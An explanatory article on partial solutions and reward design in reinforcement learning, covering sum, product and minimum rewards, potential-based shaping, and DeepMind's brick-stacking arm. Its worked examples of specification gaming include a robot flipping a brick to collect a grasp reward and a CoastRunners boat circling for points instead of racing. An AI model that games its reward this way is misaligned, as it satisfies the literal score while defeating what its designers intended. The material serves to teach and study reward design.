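# Partial solutions in reinforcement learning when a reward requires several things at once

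## Reward specifications with several required terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and, in recent years, train language models.

Many of these tasks have several requirements that must all be met at once. A language model, for example, should answer correctly, briefly and in the right format, so a correct answer that runs to nine pages is not acceptable. Trained systems often meet some of the requirements and neglect the rest, as when a robot arm learns to grasp a brick but never stacks it. Such behaviour is a partial solution. It can arise because training went badly, or because training worked well under a scoring rule that favoured meeting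 only some of the requirements.

### Learning to make tea

Take a kitchen robot that has to make a cup of tea. The water must be hot, the tea must be in the cup, and the cup must end up on the table. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its next movement from what its sensors show. After each movement it receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has arranged to be high when things go well. The *return* is the total reward over one whole attempt, and training looks for the policy with the highest return on average. (The "on average" will matter later, because kitchens are full of chance.)

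Designers usually *discount* later rewards, which means multiplying a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step it takes to arrive. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives an example with a factor of 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker policy scores slightly better. With a factor of zero, only the next reward would count.

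At the start of training, the network's choices are close to random, and the robot can learn only from what it tries. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the one that looks best so far. A simple method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. When the learner is a language model, the policy writes text instead of moving an arm, and training usually relies on *policy gradient* methods, which sample outputs, score them, and raise the probability of those that scored above average.

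A *reward specification* consists of the reward function and the conditions the designer means it to encode. Each condition is a *term*, and so is the component of the reward that measures it. The tea specification is *conjunctive*, meaning it holds only if every term holds. The most literal reward for it is *all-or-nothing*, giving 1 for hot tea on the table and 0 for anything else. That reward is also *sparse*, meaning it is rarely anything but zero. Designers commonly make it less sparse in two ways. A *shaping reward* is extra reward for progress, such as moving the gripper nearer to the kettle. *Partial credit* is reward for meeting some of the terms, such as a third of a point for hot water. Partial credit often serves as shaping too.

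### Sum, product and minimum

Training needs a single number, so a designer with several terms has to combine them. Give each term a score between 0 and 1. The *sum* adds the scores, usually after multiplying each by a weight. The *product* multiplies the scores together. The *minimum* keeps the lowest score and throws the others away. With equal weights, four pairs of scores come out like this:

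| Scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An output that scores 0.9 on one term and 0.1 on the other has the same sum as an output that scores 0.5 on both. The product is higher for the balanced output, at 0.25 versus 0.09, and so is the minimum, at 0.5 versus 0.1. When every score is either 0 or 1, the product and the minimum both equal the all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if every term holds and 0 otherwise, while the sum counts the terms that hold.

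The most common way to combine reward components is to add them, according to *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020). In language-model training, *Instructions are all you need* (2025) scores each constraint in an instruction separately and averages the scores. For any one instruction, this ranks the answers in the same order as an equally weighted sum would.

Mysore and colleagues object that a sum lets success on one objective make up for failure on another, so training may produce a policy that ignores some objectives altogether. They multiplied the terms instead, because a product is closer to a logical AND. They tested this on a small racing drone, whose earlier controller had been trained with a sum of five terms, two of them with coefficients of a billion. Of dozens of policies trained in simulation with that sum, only one proved controllable in real flight.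 The new reward was the product of three terms, one each for following the pilot's commands, keeping motor signals smooth and holding a steady level of thrust. Training time fell from nearly nine hours to under fifty minutes, and the new policies transferred to the real drone without a search for one that worked. In test flights the drone drew 5.86 amps on average, compared with 22.87 for the best older policy.

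The team also changed what the network could observe and how it generated practice manoeuvres, so multiplication can't be credited with all of that. The evidence is cleaner on standard benchmark tasks, where the team switched from adding reward terms to multiplying them and reported much less variance between training runs, with comparable or better performance.

A drawback of the product is that it shrinks as more scores below 1 are multiplied together. Ten terms at 0.9 each give 0.35, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Mysore and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean (the k-th root of the product of k scores), which is 0.9 in the ten-term example. They also added a small constant to each score so that the result would still depend on the other scores when one was zero.

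Taking the minimum of the scores is stricter than multiplying them. At scores of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the weak score by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the product, and raising the strong score by the same amount adds 0.01. The minimum rises only if the weak score improves. With ten terms, the policy therefore learns nothing from the other nine scores. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes a similar approach, a penalty that grows large as soon as any one reward is low, however good the others are.

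### Why full success is rare

Each term that a reward requires makes full success rarer, and the effect compounds. Suppose a task has ten independent terms and an untrained policy meets each of them half the time. It meets all ten in one of every 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tries on average. If training draws 16 outputs for a prompt, the chance that at least one is a full success is 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁶, or about 1.6%. In all other groups, every output scores zero, so none beats the group average and there is nothing to reinforce. This problem affects Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that scores each output against others for the same prompt. A 50% chance of at least one full success would take about 710 samples, and each further term of the same difficulty roughly doubles that number.

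Under an all-or-nothing reward, an output that meets nine of the ten terms earns zero, the same as an output that meets none. If the reward were the sum of the terms instead, the first output would earn more. Among 16 outputs, the best would typically meet about eight terms and the worst about two, so their rewards would differ enough for training to learn from.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives a nearly pure example. The learner sees a row of n bits and a target row, flips one bit per step, and receives −1 at every step until the whole row matches, so each bit is a required term. The deep Q-network, a standard algorithm of the time that learns to estimate the return from each available action, solved the puzzle only for rows of up to 13 bits. In a similar puzzle in *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), policy-gradient learners reached excellent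 policies at 8 bits but did no better than chance at 16, because they hardly ever came across a reward. The learner only has to flip the bits that are wrong, but 16 bits have 65,536 settings, and a learner that never reaches the target has no way to discover this rule.

Partial credit solves this toy version, since a reward that falls with the number of wrong bits guides the agent to the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead replayed failed attempts as if the row each one ended on had been the target, which turns a failure into a successful example of reaching some goal. With that change, the same algorithm handled 50 bits. On their simulated robot tasks, the method also did better with sparse rewards than with shaped ones. It requires tasks in which the goal can vary and any outcome could have been the goal, so it suits bit rows and box positions better than making tea.

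In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 language models on prompts with up to twelve constraints, such as a banned letter or an exact number of paragraphs, and used fixed rules to check every one. At eight constraints, the models met any given constraint about 41% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Keeping the best of five attempts raised the number of constraints met by only one or two. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports a similar drop for coding requests. With three or more instructions, most of the advanced models it tested scored below 50 on satisfying all of them.

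Vasileva finds that failures are nearly independent (the average correlation between pairs of constraints is 0.067) and attributes the collapse more to the accumulation of constraints than to clashes between particular ones. The pooled figures don't fit independence, though, because 0.41 to the eighth power is under 0.1%, far below 5.7%. Much of the gap probably comes from pooling strong and weak models, since a few strong ones can produce most of the full successes while the average stays low.

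Success on one term can also make success on others more likely. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of AI models must work out a shared procedure and cut the right wires. They succeeded 79% of the time when the task required one cut. Five independent cuts at that rate would all succeed 31% of the time, but the teams managed 52%, since a team that gets the first cut right can reuse its procedure for the others. These numbers are rough because there were only nine episodes for each model and variant. Still, the ten-term calculation fits a list of unrelated skills much better than five repetitions of the same skill.

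### What partial credit pays for

When an agent keeps getting zero reward, designers add rewards for parts of the task. The agent then also gets some reward for a partial solution, usually early in training.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) isolates the effect with two constraints on a language model's output. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the output satisfied, and the other gave credit only when the output satisfied both. If the model started out about equally likely to satisfy either constraint, both rewards tended to work well. If one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one under partial credit but both under the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases with this imbalance, the model sometimes learned both constraints quickly under partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

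Simple arithmetic helps explain the mixed result. Let p and q be the independent probabilities of meeting the easy and hard constraints. The expected reward is (p + q)/2 under partial credit and pq under all-or-nothing. A small gain in q therefore raises the expected reward by half that gain under partial credit, whatever the value of p. Under all-or-nothing, it raises the expected reward by p times the gain, which is more when p exceeds one half. But learning from the all-or-nothing reward depends on full successes, and there are almost none if q starts at one in ten thousand.

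Grading each constraint by degree instead of pass or fail gives training even more signal, but it creates another problem, because an answer with several near misses can outscore one that satisfies more constraints. Suppose there are four constraints. Answer A satisfies two and scores 0.9 on each of the others. Answer B satisfies three and scores 0.7 on the last. A plain average ranks A higher, at 0.95 to 0.925, although B meets more of the user's requirements. *ScopeIF* (2026) prevents this by counting the constraints that the answer fully satisfies and adding only the *average* grade of the failed ones, so that all the near misses together are worth less than one more satisfied constraint. A then gets (2 + 0.9)/4 = 0.725, and B keeps its 0.925. An answer that satisfies three of the four constraints still earns at least 0.75, so a policy can neglect a hard constraint and still score fairly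 well.

*Potential-based shaping* gives partial credit in a way that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It avoids the problem in Murphy's example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state looks, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor.

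For the tea robot, let the potential be 1 when the kettle is full and 0 when it is empty. With γ at 0.99, filling the kettle earns a bonus of 0.99. Emptying it on the next step brings a penalty of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the two cancel. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials also cancel, and the total bonus is a constant that depends only on the starting state, provided the designer sets the potential to zero once the attempt is over. A robot that fills the kettle and then stops therefore loses the bonus at the end.

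*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) seeks the same guarantee for long chains of reasoning. It gives an attempt credit for each intermediate point it passes along a reference solution, and credit for every point if it reaches the goal, even by a different route. Otherwise, an attempt that passed many points and then failed could outscore a correct one that took a shortcut. The best policies are then the same as under a reward for reaching the goal alone. This result applies only to the best policies, and training may stop before reaching one.

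### Where partial solutions come from

A *partial solution* is a policy that reliably meets some terms of a conjunctive specification and neglects others. A robot that makes perfect tea on four days in ten and drops the cup on the other six does not have a partial solution, because it is attempting the whole task and often failing.

Sometimes the cause is *stalled learning*, in which training settles on a partial policy even though a complete one would earn the most reward. For example, the robot may soon learn to boil water, which earns it a third of a point. Most variations on that routine spill something and score lower, so training makes them rarer, and the robot stops trying the movements that would have led to tea on the table.

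A *partial optimum*, by contrast, occurs when a partial solution has the highest expected reward under the reward as written. This can happen even if complete tea scores highest. Suppose the robot gets a point at the end for each of the three terms, and the floor is so slippery that no policy can carry the cup to the table more than 40% of the time. When the robot slips, it drops the cup and ends with 0 points. Leaving the tea on the counter earns 2 points for certain, while carrying it earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average. The best policy is therefore to leave the tea on the counter, unless carrying can succeed more than two times in three. Under an all-or-nothing reward, carrying earns 0.4 on average and leaving earns 0, so the best policy is to carry. If practice could raise the success rate to 90%, carrying would earn 2.7 points on average under the sum. A robot that still left its tea on the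 counter would behave just like the first robot, but the reason would be that its learning had stalled.

A reward specification is *incomplete* if it omits a required term or measures that term by something easier to achieve. For example, if the reward uses a scale built into the table to check that the cup is on the table, a robot can satisfy that term by putting down the kettle instead. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) write in *Specification gaming* that a designer can easily miss a criterion even when the desired outcome looks simple to describe.

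A useful check is to find a complete policy, by steering the robot by hand if necessary, and measure its average return under the written reward. If that return is higher than the partial policy's, training has stalled. If it is equal or lower, the reward is at fault. In a partial optimum, the reward registers the neglected term, but reward from the other terms outweighs the loss. In an incomplete specification, the reward does not register the neglected term, so the partial policy can earn the maximum return. One system can have more than one of these problems, and for hard tasks nobody may have a complete policy to compare with.

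*Reward misspecification* is any mismatch between the reward as written and what the designer wanted, so it includes both partial optima and incomplete specifications. Learning can stall even when the reward is flawless. *Specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, is behaviour that can result from a mismatch. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended, and they attribute it to the specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Partial optima and incomplete specifications can both produce gaming. A stalled policy is not gaming in this strict sense, because it has not maximised even the written reward.

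How to fix a partial solution depends on whether the policy has stalled short of the optimum or the partial solution is itself optimal under the specified reward. More exploration or a better algorithm may help a stalled policy improve. A shaping reward may also help, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that shaping can change which policy is optimal unless it is potential-based. If it does, the designer may have replaced a stalled policy with a partial solution that is now optimal. Where the specification is slightly wrong, they expect better algorithms to make matters worse, because a very good one might find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss.

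## A robot arm that grasps a brick but does not stack it

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and press it onto another. Under some of the rewards they tried, the arm learned only to pick up the brick. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) compares four rewards for this task and lists mistakes the researchers made while designing them. These details are usually enough to tell whether learning stalled or the reward was at fault.

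### Two skills in seven and a half seconds

The arm has six joints and three fingers, and the policy sets the speed of all nine at every step. The policy's inputs include the joint angles, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the *pinch site*, roughly where the fingertips would meet if the gripper closed. An attempt lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds each, or 7.5 seconds.

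The team started from Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains two neural networks together on stored past experience. One estimates the return from each action, and the other, the policy, shifts toward actions with higher estimates. The standard version updates the networks once per step of movement. Even when every attempt began with the brick already in the gripper, a million steps at this rate brought no apparent progress toward stacking. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after about 200,000 steps.

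With more updates, an all-or-nothing reward was enough to teach the arm either half of the task, lifting a brick off the table or stacking a brick that starts in the gripper, but not the whole task. Random movements occasionally lift a brick or press a held one into place, but they are very unlikely to do both in the same attempt.

### Four rewards for the same task

Popov and colleagues therefore rewarded the arm for intermediate stages as well. They defined five components:

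| Component | What earns it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Pinch site is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | First brick is on the second | 1.0 |
| Distance to brick | Rises as the pinch site nears the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Distance to stack | Rises as the held brick nears its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |

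The arm earns these rewards at every step, for as long as the condition holds. They trained ten arms, each with a different random starting network, on each of four combinations:

| Design | Components | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Stack | Learned nothing |
| Grasp | Grasp, stack | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | Reach, grasp, stack | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further |
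| Full composite | All five | Learned the full task |

The reach-and-grasp arms had a partial solution, but it was not the best policy under their reward. The grasp component can contribute at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 over an attempt, and adding the reach component at every step would bring the total to about 56. Policies that reliably stack averaged returns above 100, most of it from the stack component, which all four designs share. A complete policy would therefore have scored far higher, so learning had stalled.

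A few of the arms trained with the grasp reward learned the full task when some training attempts began with the brick already in the gripper. This changed the arms' experience but not the reward.

A likely reason for the stall is that the reward stops changing after the grasp. Once the brick is 3 cm up, the grasp component gives 0.25 wherever the arm moves it, so the reward doesn't favour any direction until the arm happens to complete a stack. Reach credit helps the arm learn to grasp sooner, but doesn't help it learn to stack after that. The distance-to-stack component does, because it increases the reward slightly with every centimetre the brick moves toward the second brick.

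### Three mistakes in the reward

None of these shaping rewards is potential-based. Popov and colleagues warn that on complex tasks a small mistake in such a reward can make learning fail completely, and they describe three failures from their own work. They don't say which reward components were active in each failure, so any diagnosis is partly inference.

In one failure, the arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The grasp component gives the same reward for any grip that lifts the brick, including one that leaves a finger in the way of the other brick. By the time the arm begins to stack, it has already learned a grip that yields 0.25 a step, and changing that grip means dropping the brick many times. If the stack component was active, this is stalled learning, because a better grip would have led to a reward of 1.0 a step.

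In another failure, the arm held the brick but never stacked it, because the grasp reward stopped before the stack reward began. The 3 cm rule may explain this gap. The arm has to lower the brick to put it in place, and if the brick drops below 3 cm on the way, the arm earns no reward for those steps.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left. If it keeps holding, it earns 0.25 × 100 = 25. If it tries to stack, it earns nothing for 10 steps, then 1.0 a step for the other 90 if it succeeds, or nothing if it fails. If it succeeds with probability p, the attempt earns 90p on average, which exceeds 25 only if p is above about 0.28. An arm early in training that succeeds 5% of the time would average 4.5 and earn much more by holding, while one that succeeds 95% of the time would average 85.5 and earn much more by trying to stack.

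The best policy is therefore to stack, provided practice can bring the success rate above 28%. An arm that only holds the brick has stalled, because it would have to make many badly paid attempts before it became good enough for stacking to pay. If no amount of practice could reach 28%, holding would be a partial optimum. The threshold also depends on the circumstances:

| Situation | Success rate needed |
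|---|---|
| 100 steps left, as above | 28% |
| Same, but after a failure the arm can pick up the brick again in 10 steps | 7% |
| 20 steps left | 50% |
| 13 steps left | Stacking never pays |
| 100 steps left, discount factor of 0.9 | 72% |

Early in training, an arm is less likely to stack the brick successfully. It is also slow to grasp, which leaves fewer steps once it holds the brick and raises the chance of success it needs for stacking to yield more reward than holding. With a discount factor of 0.87 or lower, holding yields more reward even for an arm that never fails, so holding is a partial optimum at every skill level.

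Giving the grasp reward during the 10 unrewarded steps would lower the threshold only from 28% to 25%. The missing reward probably harms exploration more, because an arm that lowers the brick slightly loses reward at once and gets none back unless it completes the stack.

In the third failure, the arm flips the brick instead of grasping it. According to the reward table in the 2017 paper, a brick can be 3 cm above the tabletop only if the arm is holding it. But one version of the reward measured height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasp reward by turning the brick over to raise that point.

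This is an incomplete specification, because the reward measured grasping by something easier to achieve. If the stack component was also active, learning had stalled too, since flipping the brick earned 0.25 a step and stacking it would have earned 1.0. In that case, correcting the measurement would have stopped the flipping, but the arm might still have learned only to hold the brick.

### How the story changed in the retelling

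The flipped brick became much better known through Krakovna and colleagues, who used it in 2020 as their first example of specification gaming. In their account, the agent received reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it flipped the brick instead of stacking it, which was harder. They say a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

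The description suggests that more height brought more reward. One reader asked why the arm had not put the red brick upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised the bottom face further. Victoria Krakovna replied that the reward was a fixed bonus for grasping, given whenever the bottom face was above 3 cm. Stacking the brick upside down would have been harder and would have got the same reward. She agreed that the description made the reward sound proportional to height and said she would correct it.

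The simpler version still appears in *Reward Hacking*, a set of university lecture slides by Hasegawa-Johnson, which gives the reward as the height of the red brick's bottom plane.

The difference affects the diagnosis, because flipping earns the full grasp reward only if that reward is a fixed bonus. If the reward were proportional to height, flipping would be a poor policy, since lifting the brick high would earn more. Both retellings also omit the separate reward of 1.0 for stacking. The flip was one of several problems the team met while designing the reward, and their finished policies stack reliably, but a reader of either retelling could easily conclude that the project ended with an arm that flips bricks.

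### Starting partway through the task

Popov and colleagues also made success easier to come across by starting some attempts partway through the task.

In the simple version, each attempt began either with both bricks on the table or with the first brick already in the gripper. This improved the results for every reward except the sparse one, with which the arm still learned nothing. Perhaps the two starts were too far apart. An arm that began with both bricks on the table had to reach the first brick, close its fingers and lift before it got to anything like the second start, and the sparse reward was zero along the way.

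The finer version uses a controller that can already do the task to spread the starting points along the whole solution. Before each attempt, the computer runs this controller for a random number of steps, from one up to the number a full solution usually takes. The learner then takes over from wherever the arm is.

To see why this helps, suppose a solution consists of ten short stretches, and random movement has a one in ten chance of completing each. A random policy that starts with the brick on the table completes the task once in ten billion attempts, but one that starts at the last stretch succeeds once in ten. After the learner learns to finish from there, it can start one stretch earlier, where it only has to reach a position from which it can already finish. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stretch, back to the brick on the table.

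With these starts, the sparse reward was enough for all the arms to learn to stack robustly within a million steps, which is less than an hour of movement on 16 simulated robots. Learning the full task without such a controller took up to ten million steps. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the million steps don't include training the controller that supplied the starts. On a real robot, a human demonstrator could supply the starts instead.

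The method also removes the need for a grasp component. This avoids two of the mistakes described above, because an arm rewarded only for stacking neither loses reward for lowering the brick nor gains reward for flipping it. The test for a completed stack still has to be correct.

Popov and colleagues tested their trained policies on 1,000 random starts for each task. The policies succeeded 99.2% of the time at grasping, 98.2% at stacking a brick already in the gripper, and 95.5% at the full task. If success at grasping and success at stacking were independent, the full task would succeed about 97.4% of the time. The small shortfall, about two percentage points, may come from grips that are good enough to lift the brick but awkward for stacking it.

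### Staged rewards since 2017

Later work at DeepMind removed the gap between holding and stacking. Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, trained arms to stack objects with slanted, rounded or elongated shapes. Their shaped reward has five stages: grasp, lift, hover, stack and leave. Each stage has a score between 0 and 1 and becomes active when its score passes 0.1. The arm receives

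r = (k + R) / 5

where R is the score of the highest active stage and k is the number of stages below it. A perfect lift pays (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4. Hovering pays at least 0.42 and at most 0.6, a stack pays 0.8, and letting go and moving the gripper away raises the reward to as much as 1. Moving up a stage therefore never costs the arm any reward.

The reward also measures height from the object's centre, and lifting starts to count only when the centre is 5.5 cm above the floor. Turning a small object over hardly moves its centre, so flipping it earns no reward for lifting.

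The formula as printed has a different weakness, because a stage can be active even when the stages below it are not. The hover score depends only on the object's distance from a point 4 cm above the centre of the lower object. An object lying on the floor 6 cm from that point would score about 0.67, so the arm would receive a reward of about 0.53 without lifting anything, which is more than it gets for a perfect lift elsewhere. A single policy still learned to stack all five test combinations, but training could stall on a shortcut like pushing the objects together.

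Lee and colleagues judged success on the real robot with a separate all-or-nothing test. The upper object's centre had to be more than 2.5 cm above the lower one's and within 3 cm of it horizontally, with the gripper open. The stack also had to be standing at the end of the attempt, so an object that passed through the right position and then fell off did not count.

Engineers still write staged rewards by hand. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) uses weighted rewards for approaching an object, grasping it and carrying it to a goal. The grasp reward requires contact and a stable closed gripper, which measures grasping more directly than height does. For a new task, the designer has to list the stages again and find a distance or contact signal for each.

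Much recent work tries to learn the stages from recordings instead. *SARM* (2025) trains a model to predict which stage a robot has reached and how far it has progressed within that stage. According to *SARM2* (2026), such models are accurate but need labels for every new task, while general vision-language models work across many tasks but judge progress too coarsely. *SARM2* tries to combine accuracy with broad use by sorting movements into 22 classes that many tasks share.

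*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 expert demonstrations per task. A vision-language model divides each video into K stages, and two other networks learn to recognise the current stage and estimate progress within it. The reward is 1 on success and otherwise (k + p)/K, where k is the number of completed stages and p is the progress through the current one. The formula is nearly the same as the hand-written one from 2021, but the stages are learned from video.

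For grasping tasks, the system includes a check that holds the reward at the grasp stage until a network detects a stable grasp. When Yang and colleagues removed this check, the reward advanced as soon as the gripper was close to the object, and the arm often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. This is the same type of error as the flipped brick, except that the reward treated closeness, rather than height, as evidence of a grasp.

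The full system was tested against other rewards on three precise tasks, with these success rates over 50 attempts:

| Reward | Pull a cube | Push a cube | Pick up a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Hand-written | 95.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Learned stages | 95.9% | 94.3% | 63.2% |

A reward with learned stages matches the hand-written reward for pushing and pulling but falls 33 points short on the task that requires a grasp. The hand-written reward has an advantage on the grasping task because it uses exact positions from the simulator, while the learned reward relies on detecting a grasp in images where the gripper takes up only a small area.

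The learned reward is also almost as high for nearly finishing as for finishing. With four stages, an arm that is nine tenths of the way through the last one receives 0.975 a step, compared with 1 for success. If a failed attempt meant losing all further reward, as in the brick example, trying to finish would increase the arm's expected reward only if it succeeded more than 97.5% of the time. The results for pushing and pulling suggest this was not a serious obstacle in those tasks, but it could matter in tasks where the last movement often goes wrong.

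*RoboLongR* (2026) addresses the wider problem that an estimate of progress does not show whether the earlier steps took place. It trains its reward model on the order of the stages and gives the model a memory of what the robot has done so far. It also compares the model's scores with a sparse signal of final success. When failed attempts keep earning high scores, the system uses them to correct the reward, so the designer does not have to anticipate every shortcut.

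## A racing boat that collects points and never finishes

In the computer game CoastRunners, the player races a boat around a course against other boats. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly and, if possible, ahead of the others. But the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, and players instead score by hitting targets along the route.

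Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write that they assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they used the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems handle racing games. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

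The agent earned more under the written reward than a boat that races properly, so its learning had not stalled. The loop is a partial optimum, at least compared with normal racing. Clark and Amodei don't say whether some odder plan, such as circling for a while and then finishing, would have scored higher still. The specification was also incomplete, because it measured progress by hits on targets, and a boat can keep hitting targets without making progress.

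Clark and Amodei suggest three remedies, all of which add information that the score lacks. An agent that imitates human players would finish the race, because nearly all humans try to. A person could rate the agent's attempts, and they think a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. The agent could also train on many racing games and infer that finishing is usually the point. They add that this inference could go wrong too, because an agent that has seen many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

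### What a finishing bonus would have to be worth

A more obvious repair is to add points for finishing, but a bonus that is too small changes nothing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that circling earns 1 point every 10 steps, that finishing takes 50 steps and earns 5 points, and that the discount factor is 0.99. Circling forever is then worth

0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + … = 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.5

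and finishing is worth 5 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 3.0. The reward now includes the missing term, so the specification is no longer incomplete in that respect, but the partial optimum is still there. The bonus would have to be above 15.6 to make finishing the better choice.

Changing the discount factor doesn't help:

| Discount factor | Circling forever | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
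| 0.999 | 99 | 4.8 |

With these numbers, circling is worth at least 2.4 times as much as finishing at every discount factor. A low discount factor shrinks the distant bonus more than the nearby targets, and a high one makes the endless supply of targets more valuable.

A time limit causes a different problem. Suppose the game stops after 1,000 steps, there is no discounting, and the bonus for finishing is 10. A boat that heads straight for the finish earns 10, and one that only circles earns 100. But a boat that circles for 950 steps and then finishes earns 95 + 10 = 105. The best policy therefore finishes the race as late as possible, even though a racing boat should finish quickly.

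### A bicycle that went in circles

The same thing had happened 18 years earlier with a bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward whenever it was heading towards the goal and lost nothing when it turned back.

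Klassen's (2016) university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simpler version of this problem, in which an agent moves along a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. The agent then earns 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. If it repeats this often enough, it earns more than the 100 points at the goal.

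The fix in the slides is to subtract 3 for each step in the wrong direction. A step back now scores −4, so going forward and back totals −2, the same as two steps scored before the designer added anything to the reward.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form of this repair, which is potential-based shaping. As with the tea robot, each move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the discounted new potential minus the old one. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

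[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), regardless of the states visited in between.

If the attempt ends at s_T and the designer has set the potential of every end state to zero, the total from shaping is −Φ(s₀). The total is the same if the attempt never ends, provided the potential is bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy that starts from s₀ by the same constant, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

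Suppose the boat loops across the lagoon and back, taking one step each way, and its potential is 4 on the near side and 5 on the far side. Crossing earns 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 0.95. Coming back earns 0.99 × 4 − 5 = −1.04, or about −1.03 after discounting, so the round trip loses 0.08. If the attempt ends on the next step, the potential drops from 4 to zero, and discounting over the two earlier steps reduces that loss to 3.92. The total is −4.00, exactly what the boat would have got by ending the attempt without crossing.

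*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the looser claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. Single steps around a cycle can earn a positive reward, as the crossing does here. The theorem rules out a policy that raises its total return by looping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling can make a wrong policy the best one in some environment. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer would have to show this for each game.

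According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the only requirement in tasks of finite length is that the potential is zero at the end. When a time limit cuts an attempt short, a small part of the potential can remain. The navigation tasks in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) have a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, so the remainder is at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 4%, of the largest potential.

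### Choosing a potential

The best possible potential for a state is the return that the best policy would get from there. Klassen points out that this choice makes the best achievable return zero from every state. An agent can then find the best action by looking one step ahead, since every mistake brings an immediate penalty. Nobody knows this potential in advance, because that would amount to having solved the task, but a rough estimate of it is a sensible place to begin.

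Ng and colleagues tried such estimates on a task with several requirements. An agent on a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and each step gives a reward of −1. Their potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is the estimated number of steps needed. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45, rises to −35 after one flag, and reaches −5 after all four. The agent gets 10 points of partial credit per flag, but the best policy is still to finish.

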